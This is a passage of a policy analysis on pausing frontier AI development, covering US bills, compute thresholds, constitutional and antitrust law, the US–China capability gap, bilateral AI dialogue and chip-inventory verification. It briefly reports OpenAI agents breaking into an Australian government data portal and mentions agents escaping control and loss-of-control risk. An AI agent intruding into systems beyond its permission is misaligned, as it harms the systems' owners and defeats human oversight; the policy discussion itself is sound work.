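| Sanders–Casar pause | More than 10^25 training operations | Congress starts it; the new department's rules end it | Development of advanced systems | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company | In committee |
| Sanders–Casar ban | "Artificial superintelligence" | The new department enforces it | Development and deployment, permanently | The same; the department also supervises destruction of the system | In committee |
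| Amodei's blocking power | Unacceptable risk, or safety that lags behind capability | A government agency | Training, internal use or release of that model | A blocking order; companies stay liable for harm | Outline for a law |
| Amodei's waiting period | A large gain in capability | The law, with extensions by the agency | Use of the new model to improve later ones | As above | Outline for a law |

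Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

The proposals differ most in what happens when officials do nothing. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, covered development stays illegal until the department acts. Under Amodei's outline, a company could go ahead unless an agency stopped it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) shows the danger of the second approach in its comments on another plan to make developers submit models to CAISI before release. Under that plan, CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing, which is thin.

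American drug law once had the same weakness. Under a 1938 act, a new drug could go on sale unless the Food and Drug Administration objected, normally within 60 days. Congress changed this in 1962, after thalidomide had injured thousands of babies abroad, and companies have needed approval before selling a new drug ever since.

The Sanders–Casar pause could last much longer than its supporters expect, because its length depends on how fast a new department can work. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later, and its main mortgage rules took effect in January 2014. At that speed, an AI pause would last three and a half years. A president could also end the pause early by choosing a secretary who issued weak rules, or prolong it by preventing any rules from being issued. Congress could reduce this discretion by including in the statute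 minimum conditions for resuming development and a date by which it must vote again.

The waiting period may have the opposite problem of gaining too little time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from dangerous capability levels. Six full waits of 60 days would total almost a year. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate a delay of about four months, because researchers would keep working with the previous, only slightly worse model during each wait. They used AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their result is not an independent check on Lifland's estimates. It suggests that the agency's power to extend the wait matters more than whether the law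 starts at 60 days or 90.

Amodei also wants a federal law to set minimum standards, leaving states free to go further in most areas. He would still let people sue a company for harm even if it had complied with the law. thezvi agrees with both points, though he would let Congress override state rules on issues such as deepfakes and content labelling. With a federal minimum, California could keep its own limits on OpenAI and Anthropic after a national pause ended.

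Another Sanders bill, S. 4214, would forbid the construction of new data centres until lawmakers pass AI safety legislation (U.S. Congress, March 2026). The bill avoids defining AI models, and an inspector can easily recognise a building site. But developers could keep training on the chips they already have, so the moratorium would slow them gradually and would not stop a dangerous run.

### What 10^25 operations would catch

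In 2023 only the largest models exceeded 10^25 operations. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that level. At the realistic chip speed used earlier, a training run of that size takes about 7 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which costs roughly $14 million if a chip rents for $2 an hour. Many companies far from the frontier can now afford that, and the pause would cover them too.

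The threshold would also miss some capable models. Engineers estimate the size of a training run by multiplying the parameters (weights) that a model uses for each token by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. DeepSeek's V3 model used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is a third of the threshold. DeepSeek built its R1 model on V3, and R1's success helped cut Nvidia's market value by almost $600 billion in one day in January 2025.

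A fixed compute threshold also becomes less effective as training methods improve. Grok 4's training run in 2025 used 50 times the threshold of 10^25 operations. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, someone could train an equally capable model below the threshold by early 2029.

Lawmakers could address the first problem by adding a test of company size. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, similarly distinguishes a "frontier developer" from a "large frontier developer". It also defines a "substantial modification", which any law must do to prevent developers from avoiding the rules by retraining an old model. Congress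 would have to let an agency lower the threshold as training methods improve.

### Can a law define superintelligence?

The sponsors' own definitions show how much a ban's scope depends on a few words. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from before they filed the bill, included AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as any system that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that models already on sale meet that definition. The release that accompanied the bill, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, has a narrower definition that covers AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains".

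The narrower definition still leaves developers unsure whether it covers their systems. The human it refers to could be an average adult or the best expert in each field, and nobody has agreed on a list of domains. The definition also covers a system capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, which testers could not safely confirm by experiment.

Constitutional due process requires a criminal law to give people fair warning of what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law because judges could not tell how much risk made a crime a "violent felony". A developer facing 20 years in prison would have at least as strong a complaint. An engineer might also commit the crime without knowing it, because a model's abilities are uncertain until training ends.

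Congress dealt with a similar problem in the Atomic Energy Act, which makes it illegal to possess plutonium or enriched uranium without a licence, so prosecutors don't have to prove how large an explosion someone could have caused. A superintelligence law could likewise make it a crime to start a large training run without permission, or to let AI systems develop a successor without human approval. Officials would use the definition of superintelligence to decide which projects to refuse. A company that was unsure could ask them for an answer before it started, and judges tolerate more vagueness in business regulation when companies can do this.

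With that change, the ban is probably enforceable against large developers. If the definition has to support criminal charges by itself, it probably isn't.

### Is training a model speech?

Federal appeals courts have held that the First Amendment can protect computer code as speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program without an export licence. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. The Sixth Circuit took a similar view of source code in 2000.

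The argument that the First Amendment protects model weights is weaker than the one for source code, because people can read source code but can't learn much by reading billions of numbers that an algorithm has adjusted. A company could reply that researchers study weights to find out how a model works, and that publishing them lets others check the company's claims. The Supreme Court hasn't decided the question.

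Even if weights are speech, the government can regulate what they do. In 2001 the Second Circuit upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech, but upheld the order because it targeted the program's function, not any idea it expressed. Courts uphold such a rule if it serves an important public interest and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary.

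A limit on training operations should pass that test fairly easily, because it applies to the use of machines regardless of what the model will output, and engineers could still write about their work. The government's most helpful precedent is *TikTok v. Garland*. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it shut down in the United States. The justices assumed that the law affected speech but gave considerable weight to Congress's judgement about national security. That judgement concerned a foreign adversary's control of Americans' data, so the government would need separate evidence that American AI companies pose a danger.

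A ban on publishing weights would be harder to defend because judges are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission before publication. The Institute for Law & AI has warned of this problem with export controls. Such a ban would be more likely to survive if it set officials a short deadline, provided for a quick court decision and required the government to prove the danger. It should also bar officials from refusing a model because of the political opinions in its answers.

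Restrictions on research papers would be the hardest to defend in court. A law that bans publishing a better training method restricts speech because of its content, and courts rarely allow that. In 1979 a federal judge did temporarily stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information.

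This is mainly a problem for a long pause, which would probably need limits on research as well as training. Congress could probably restrict experiments by limiting the computing power they use, but it would find it very hard to stop scientists from sharing ideas that need no further experiments.

### How much can Congress leave to an agency?

Congress has clear authority to regulate AI development, even when a company trains a model only for itself, because the work is part of a national market. Congress can't hand its lawmaking power over to an agency entirely, so a statute has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has not struck down a law for lacking one since 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it voted six to three to uphold a scheme that let regulators set the fees that pay for rural telephone service.

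A company is more likely to win by arguing that an agency has gone beyond the statute. That argument succeeded in the eviction case and in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Court held that regulators need clear permission from Congress before they make decisions of vast economic importance. Since 2024, judges have also stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law. If Congress wants an agency to lower the compute threshold or decide what counts as a frontier model, it should explicitly give the agency those powers.

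If the agency could extend Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days without limit, it could keep a new model out of AI research for years. Congress could avoid a dispute by specifying what evidence justifies an extension and how long the total wait can last.

### Hearings and compensation

A statute that stops every developer above a threshold doesn't have to give each one a hearing first, because due process doesn't require individual hearings for general laws. An order against one company generally does require a hearing first, and the lack of one was one reason Anthropic won its procurement case before Judge Lin. In a real emergency, officials can act first if they give the owner a prompt hearing afterwards, as health inspectors do when they seize rotten food. An order to halt a dangerous training run could work the same way, perhaps with a hearing within days. Congress should avoid naming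 particular companies in the statute, since the Constitution forbids laws that punish someone without a trial.

The precedents favour the government on whether it would owe AI companies compensation for a pause, despite the billions they have invested in chips. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and courts sometimes treat a very burdensome regulation as a taking. In 1942 the War Production Board closed most American gold mines so that their workers and equipment could go to more useful mines. The owners sued, and in 1958 the Supreme Court held that the government owed them nothing. In 2002 the Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

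AI companies would have an even weaker claim if a pause let them keep selling existing models, because their chips could still earn money. They would have a stronger claim if officials took over a data centre or published trade secrets that companies had shared in confidence. A claim over the forced destruction of a model would fall in between. In 1928 the Court allowed Virginia to have diseased cedar trees cut down, without paying for them, to protect nearby apple orchards. To rely on that ruling, the government would need good evidence that the model was comparably dangerous.

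Congress could also voluntarily compensate the companies. At $2 per chip per hour, keeping 100,000 chips idle for six months would cost about $870 million. Payment would weaken the companies' claims of hardship, though the companies that had bought the most chips would receive the most money.

### Lawsuits during a pause

A court could effectively end a pause long before deciding whether it was constitutional. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges can generally suspend a government policy only for the people or companies that sued. If OpenAI won an order suspending the pause, it could resume training while Anthropic and Google could not, so they would quickly sue too.

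The TikTok law sent all challenges to a single appeals court, and the Supreme Court ruled less than nine months after the president signed it. An AI statute could speed up litigation by using the same route with tighter deadlines. Even then, a six-month pause might end before the final ruling, so its fate would probably depend on whether the court granted the companies' initial request to suspend the law. The government would need to publish its evidence of danger with the law so that the evidence was ready for that first hearing.

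A pause law could survive in court and still go unenforced. Three days after the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law, President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he renewed the order several times. Congress could guard against this by also letting state attorneys general sue developers that break the pause.

### Why the companies can't simply agree

A pact among the developers to delay better products could itself be illegal, because it looks very much like an agreement between competitors to restrain trade, which the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids. A company can be fined up to $100 million and an executive imprisoned for up to ten years, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses. In his September essay, Amodei called some useful kinds of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support, according to The Indian Express'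 *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Good intentions are a poor defence for restricting competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept safety as a justification.

Competition authorities have also acted against companies that agreed to slow down research. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies would have a more sympathetic motive, since they would be delaying a danger rather than a remedy, but they would still have to persuade a judge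 that the agreement wasn't a way to save money or protect their lead.

Under antitrust law, each company can delay its own model, as Anthropic did, and companies can lobby together for a law that binds them all. They can probably also agree to admit outside evaluators, because that doesn't limit what anyone produces. They would risk breaking antitrust law if they agreed on how large their training runs may be or when the next one may start. A letter from the Justice Department promising not to prosecute would help, but customers and state governments could still sue.

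Congress could remove that risk with a narrow antitrust exemption. It could let companies agree on the size and timing of training runs if a federal agency approved and published the agreement, and protect companies that followed the agreement from state and private lawsuits. The exemption should not cover agreements on prices, wages or customers, which have nothing to do with safety, and it should expire unless Congress renews it. The Defense Production Act's provision for voluntary agreements already offers a similar defence, but it depends on the president's approval. An American exemption would not protect the companies in Europe, so they would also need the European Commission's agreement.

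The agency would also have to watch for a pact that suits the market leaders. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to stop at their present level, they would keep their customers and save the cost of the next models. Smaller companies would need to remain free to catch up, at least to that level.

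## Would a pause in one country hand the lead to another?

A government might solve every legal and practical problem of a pause and still leave its people in more danger, because a rival could use the time to take the lead. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) gives President Trump's version of this objection, that the United States has to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins". The argument holds only if rivals would continue AI development during an American pause, they would soon catch up, and their lead would do more harm than the pause prevented.

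Amodei accepts part of this argument. Qian quotes him as writing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian regimes, Chinese projects will pull ahead. According to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, in February 2025 he wanted the United States to keep a two-year lead through export controls and use part of that time for safety. By November 2026, he thought the lead was rarely more than six to twelve months.

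### Would China carry on?

China is the only country whose companies could plausibly overtake the American leaders within a year or two. Its government may care less about building superintelligence first than many people in Washington assume. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes national programmes to get AI into factories, hospitals and government services. A country can do this with models a few months behind the best. But China's military and security agencies want AI too, and better models would help with all of these uses.

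The AI Futures Project thinks China might follow an American pause because it also wants AI development to be safe. That is possible, but Amodei said in 2025 that the Chinese side had shown little interest in American safety proposals. An American government planning a pause should assume that Chinese companies will keep developing frontier AI.

### How far behind is China?

Press reports about the gap between American and Chinese AI changed a lot in 2026. In July, after the Beijing company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described a model near the frontier that cost 40% less. By late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported a gap of six to seven months that could grow to nine.

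| Estimate | Gap | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, as cited by ChinaTalk | About 7 months on average | General capability of Chinese and American models, by public release date |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4 to 7 months | Hacking ability of two recent Chinese open-weight models against closed ones |
| AI Futures Project | 4 to 8 months | The group's judgement of the "raw capabilities lead" |
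| Amodei | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | A chief executive's judgement |

Since most of the best Chinese models are open-weight, Epoch's figure is also a rough guide to how far open models trail closed ones.

Some of the difference comes from what each estimate leaves out. Epoch can only date a model from its release, but OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk would therefore add about two months to the American lead. Amodei knows what his company has not released, which may explain why his range goes higher, though he also has a commercial interest in how policymakers see the race.

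The AI Security Institute's estimate is at the low end probably because the institute tests hacking, which is mostly coding. According to ChinaTalk, coding is where Chinese developers seem to have copied most from American models and where they are closest to the frontier. This counts against a pause because AI research is also largely coding, so the gap in the skills that would let AI improve itself may be smaller than the gap in general ability.

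Companies release models every few weeks or months, so the gap between American and Chinese models looks smallest just after a Chinese launch and largest just after an American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 also separates two questions that people often confuse. One is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, which published estimates usually measure. The other is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, which someone planning a pause needs to know.

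The two answers are the same only if both sides advance at the same steady speed. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors (*We Must Pace the Frontier*). Suppose American developers made twice as much progress in the past six months as Chinese developers usually make in that time. Chinese developers, at their usual speed, would then need a year to close a six-month gap.

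### What Chinese developers get from American ones

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has tried to estimate how far behind Chinese companies would be without distillation. According to ChinaTalk's account of its reasoning, the top American developers have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, and on past trends that alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about six and a half months, leaving a gap close to the one Epoch measures. The estimate is weakened by how little evidence there is on how much distillation helps, and some of that evidence comes from DeepSeek's published experiments with its R1 model.

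A follower can also wait a few months and buy the same training tasks for far less than the leader paid. It can learn which methods work without repeating the leader's failed experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists ways this knowledge can spread, including gossip between researchers, staff changing employers and the reconstruction of methods from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Sometimes learning that something is possible is enough to make others work seriously on it.

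Chinese developers also make discoveries of their own. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Alvin Graylin told DW that American chip restrictions had forced Chinese laboratories to be "more creative and efficient". Even if both claims are true, they don't show that China would keep its present speed on its own. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments, so there is little reason to expect one with fewer chips to find better methods faster.

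American companies have already started to cut off some of this help. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have reduced the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its testers now recover a model's hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards. The safeguards also don't hide the code a model writes or the actions it takes on a customer's computer. A Chinese developer can still train on those, and can check the code by running it.

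### How long would catching up take?

If American developers stopped completely, the time China needed would be the gap divided by its speed, counting its speed before the pause as 1. With a six-month gap and half the former speed:

6 ÷ 0.5 = 12 months

The table gives the time to close other gaps, in months.

| Gap at the start | Full speed | Three-quarters speed | Half speed | Quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
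| 4 months | 4 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
| 6 months | 6 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| 8 months | 8 | 11 | 16 | 32 |
| 12 months | 12 | 16 | 24 | 48 |

Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead corresponds to the full-speed column. In a small case that fits the rule, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches recounts. The competitors were mainly American companies, which did not depend on Anthropic the way Chinese developers may depend on American ones.

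The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted AI development. Given an American lead of four to eight months, this implies that Chinese developers would progress at one-third to two-thirds of their former speed. The Institute for Progress similarly calculates that a Chinese developer would take about 13 months to reach today's American level without any help from distillation.

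Both estimates may somewhat overstate how long the United States would keep its lead, because Chinese developers could still copy the American models already on sale. That help would run out only as they neared the frontier. If they covered the first two months of a six-month gap at full speed, the next two at three-quarters speed and the last two at half speed, they would catch up in 2 + 2.7 + 4 = 8.7 months, about three months sooner than in the simple calculation.

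If American companies waited an extra six months before each release, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and ChinaTalk argues that the balance between the two countries might hardly change. A government could combine a training pause with tighter limits on who can use the best existing models, though the companies would lose sales.

Restricting chips is the more direct way to slow China. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences meant to limit Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The Business Times cites a person familiar with Moonshot who says that if the company loses that access entirely, it expects the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more. That would be about half its current speed, if each release still brought the same improvement.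 Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, is behind schedule on its next flagship model, partly because of safeguards against distillation. These accounts come from unnamed people, and Moonshot is already looking for computing power in Europe. Still, the accounts suggest half speed is a realistic assumption if the United States keeps its restrictions.

China can't quickly replace those chips with its own. According to an analysis cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will supply only 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* adds that SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer trying to replace foreign supplies, gets fewer usable chips from its process, and those chips perform worse. Money is also a limit, as Alibaba plans to spend just over $53 billion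 on AI in three years, less than a tenth of what Anthropic alone has committed to computing.

Even after catching up, China would have to advance the frontier without a leader to follow. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei admits, especially when it comes to pushing the frontier much further. This is plausible because Chinese developers would then have to work through their own failed experiments. But that would be a poor reason to let them catch up, since they would still have all the abilities that had made the United States pause.

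### Would a Chinese lead be worse than the risk avoided?

People usually worry that the leading country would gain a military advantage. A country with better AI might find weaknesses in another's computer networks first, or design weapons faster. Amodei's objection to authoritarian states getting powerful AI first is part of the same concern.

Whether those dangers outweigh the benefits of a pause depends on three quantities that nobody can measure well. Suppose a pause lowered the chance that humans lose control of AI from 20% to 15%, but raised the chance of a lasting Chinese lead by 10 percentage points. The pause would be worthwhile if a Chinese lead was less than half as bad as losing control. Someone who thinks losing control would probably kill everyone could easily accept that trade, but not someone who thinks careful engineering can already keep the risk very low.

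The five-percentage-point reduction would also have to account for mistakes in China. If Chinese developers reached the dangerous level without better safeguards, an American pause would only have changed which country took the risk.

A lead of a few months has not yet let the United States dominate China, and a Chinese lead of the same size might not let China dominate the United States. A lead would matter much more if the first country with self-improving AI could keep widening it. But a hurried developer is also most likely to lose control of its system in that situation, so people who want to race for this reason need to explain why the United States would be able to control what it built.

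### Security, staff and spare chips

A pause could even protect the American lead if companies used the time to secure their models against theft. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights. If it is, China also gets the advances that American companies make.

If the United States were six months ahead but Chinese spies could copy a new model two months after it was finished, the real lead over the Chinese state would be two months. A six-month pause, with China progressing at half speed, would reduce the original lead to three months. But if the companies had made theft impossible by the end of the pause, those three months would be a real lead, one month longer than before. AI Futures Project makes the same argument without the numbers.

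The condition that theft becomes impossible is hard to meet, because strong defences against state hackers may take years to build, even with help from intelligence agencies. Congress could at least make sure that companies use the time to build them. Wiblin suggests a law requiring companies to stop the theft before they train more powerful models.

Losing researchers could cancel out this gain. Nobody knows how many would leave, because no country has paused frontier AI and Anthropic's six-week delay was too short to show this. Researchers who joined a Chinese company would speed it up by bringing their knowledge of American methods. Those who wanted to start a new laboratory elsewhere would struggle to find enough chips, because most are in the United States, which can restrict exports. Companies could also keep many people by moving them to work on safety, security or products, as Anthropic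 has done.

Investors have been calm so far. The journalist Reed Albergotti, cited by UA.News, argues that slowing down suits the companies because each new model costs much more than the last and investors can more easily see how a slower company would make a profit. A long pause could still worry them. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue. If investors did withdraw their money, they might put more of it into existing AI products or other industries than into foreign laboratories, for the same reason that researchers would find it hard to start a laboratory abroad.

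Ending a pause brings a different danger. If companies keep buying chips and improving their methods while they can't train, they build up a compute overhang, which is unused capacity for a much larger training run. At the growth rates assumed earlier for a chip cut-off, the first run after a one-year pause could have six times the effective computing power of the last run before it. After a six-month pause, it could have about 2.4 times as much.

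A sudden jump in AI capabilities after a pause would help the United States recover its lead, since it has most of the chips. But it would be bad for safety, because a year's improvement could arrive at once, leaving testers no intermediate models to learn from. Companies could also cause such a jump by switching chips that served customers during the pause back to training. The AI Futures Project considers a sudden jump a bigger problem after a long international agreement than after a short domestic pause. A government could make the jump smaller by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps.

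### How long could the United States pause alone?

The lead left after a pause is the original gap minus the progress the rival makes during the pause. If the gap is six months and China moves at half speed, a three-month pause would leave a lead of four and a half months, a six-month pause would leave three months, and a one-year pause would leave none.

On almost any of the current estimates, the United States could therefore probably pause for three months and keep its lead. Even with a gap of only four months and China at full speed, it would be a month ahead. A six-month pause is a reasonable risk if the gap is at least that long and China slows to about half speed. Slowing China that much probably requires strict chip controls and better protection against distillation. If China kept its full speed, a six-month pause would use up the whole lead.

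A pause of more than six months would do serious strategic harm, although China would not yet have caught up. A large training run takes about three months, and refining and testing the model takes longer still. If the government waited until Chinese models drew level, American companies would be behind until their next models were ready. It would have to end the pause while those companies still led by several months, and it would need good intelligence on Chinese progress to judge the timing.

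A nine-month or one-year pause could still make sense if Amodei's upper estimate of the gap, twelve months, is right. If China advanced at half speed during a one-year pause, the United States would still be six months ahead at the end. Such a pause could also make sense if the government thought loss of control so likely that losing the lead was the smaller danger.

Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. An American pause would probably not provide that much time unless China also agreed to slow down.

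## Could diplomacy extend a pause to rivals, and could it be checked?

If China joined a US pause, neither country would gain on the other, so the pause could last until a secret project or a third country caught up. A joint pause could therefore last years, while the United States could probably manage three to six months alone.

### Years instead of months

Suppose both countries stopped large training runs, but one secretly kept some chips. A frontier run today might use 100,000 chips. At the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year. At that rate, 1,000 hidden chips could do the same job after about 4.2 years, because 3^4.2 ≈ 100. The table gives the wait in years for hidden sites of different sizes, and for agreements that also slow research.

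| Hidden chips | Research at full speed | Research at half speed | Research at a tenth of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | 4 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 8 | 42 |
| 100 | 6 | 13 | 63 |

At the top of Barnett's range, a sixtyfold reduction a year, 1,000 chips would be enough after about 13 months. A cheat could also save time by improving an existing model instead of training a new one. The longest waits are unreliable because a single discovery could cut them short, but a pause still lasts longest if inspectors can keep hidden sites small and research slow.

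Each government would sign only if it believed that racing was dangerous for itself, for example because its own developers might lose control of a model, and if it expected to catch cheating in time. If a secret project needed 12 months to get ahead and inspectors usually found such projects within three, the other side would usually have at least nine months to restart its own work. If discovery took 11 months, it would have only one month to respond, and signing would be too risky.

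The American lead makes a pause harder to negotiate. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A freeze would require it to give up that chance. Beijing would probably want something in return for stopping in second place, and the obvious offer is advanced chips. Washington could allow their sale to Chinese data centres that inspectors monitor, on the condition that they only run existing models. But American policy is moving the other way. The Commerce Department tightened China's access to chips three days before Trump and Xi met in November.

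### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have so far discussed AI accidents and misuse, not limits on development. In 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little followed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the dialogue as part of their trade negotiations. They held the first session during trade talks in late September, China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

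Both governments announced the results at the end of Xi's state visit that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". The governments promise a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange by or in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents.

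Bessent has said the talks could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. He also expects the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's foreign ministry calls the dialogue a pathway to global governance and wants the United Nations at the centre, Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports.

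The incident channel could keep one government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. OpenAI's agents have already broken into an Australian government data portal. If an American company's agents got into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might think the intrusion was deliberate. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks it is unclear how either government would convince the other that no attack was under way.

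Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for a channel to work, each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other and employ technical staff to judge what had happened. Clayton is still considering whether to require US companies to report such incidents. Both governments would also have to be willing to answer when the other calls. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

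It is unclear whether the dialogue's November session took place. Taiwan's 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed it for November 27, and on November 24 Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in person on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it would be almost impossible for an outsider to check whether an officer had really considered a computer's recommendation before approving it.

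The summit between Trump and Xi brought no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, and China threatened to retaliate against the new chip controls. The two expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 in Miami. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", but he also thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow the talks. The talks are more likely to produce shared testing methods than a limit on training.

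### The Security Council and global rules

On 23 September, two days before the White House announced the dialogue, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI, the Associated Press reported. The council can impose binding duties on every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, so it could not order either of them to pause.

The UN Security Council could extend a US-China agreement to all other countries. In 2004 it required all states to stop terrorists and other private groups from getting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A similar resolution could require every country to register its large data centres and refuse to host training runs that the US and China had banned at home. Other countries would resent the arrangement, but developers would find it harder to move abroad.

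At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposed international regulation that could control AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's offer commits China to little while it remains vague. The United States could test how serious he is by proposing something specific, such as inspections of a few data centres in each country.

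### Counting chips and inspecting buildings

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates how close the tools for checking a halt are to being usable. The table groups some of these ratings. All three authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants such a halt, but they find that most of the plans they examine depend on tools for which nobody has a working prototype.

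| What inspectors check | No technical obstacle | Needs significant work | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where chips are | Tracking shipments; inspecting data centres | Moving chips into a few declared sites | Chips that prove their own location |
| Chip factories | Spotting new factories; confirming that one has closed | Inspecting what a working factory makes | Checking that new chips contain the required controls |
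| What chips do | Controls on a whole data centre, such as cut-off switches | Chips that can run models but not train them efficiently | Monitoring through chip hardware or software |
| People and models | Whistleblower channels; tests of models | Auditors inside companies; monitoring of research | AI auditors |

Inspectors would start counting chips at the factories, recording each chip's serial number as it left, and manufacturers and distributors would report where it went. Chips already sold would be harder to find because records are incomplete. If a country had 5 million AI chips and inspectors found 98% of them, the missing 100,000 would be enough for a frontier training run.

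Inspectors could check a declared site by sampling its chips at random. Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that all 300 are present is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The state could try to explain the gaps by reporting working chips as broken, so inspectors should watch the destruction of any chip that leaves the inventory.

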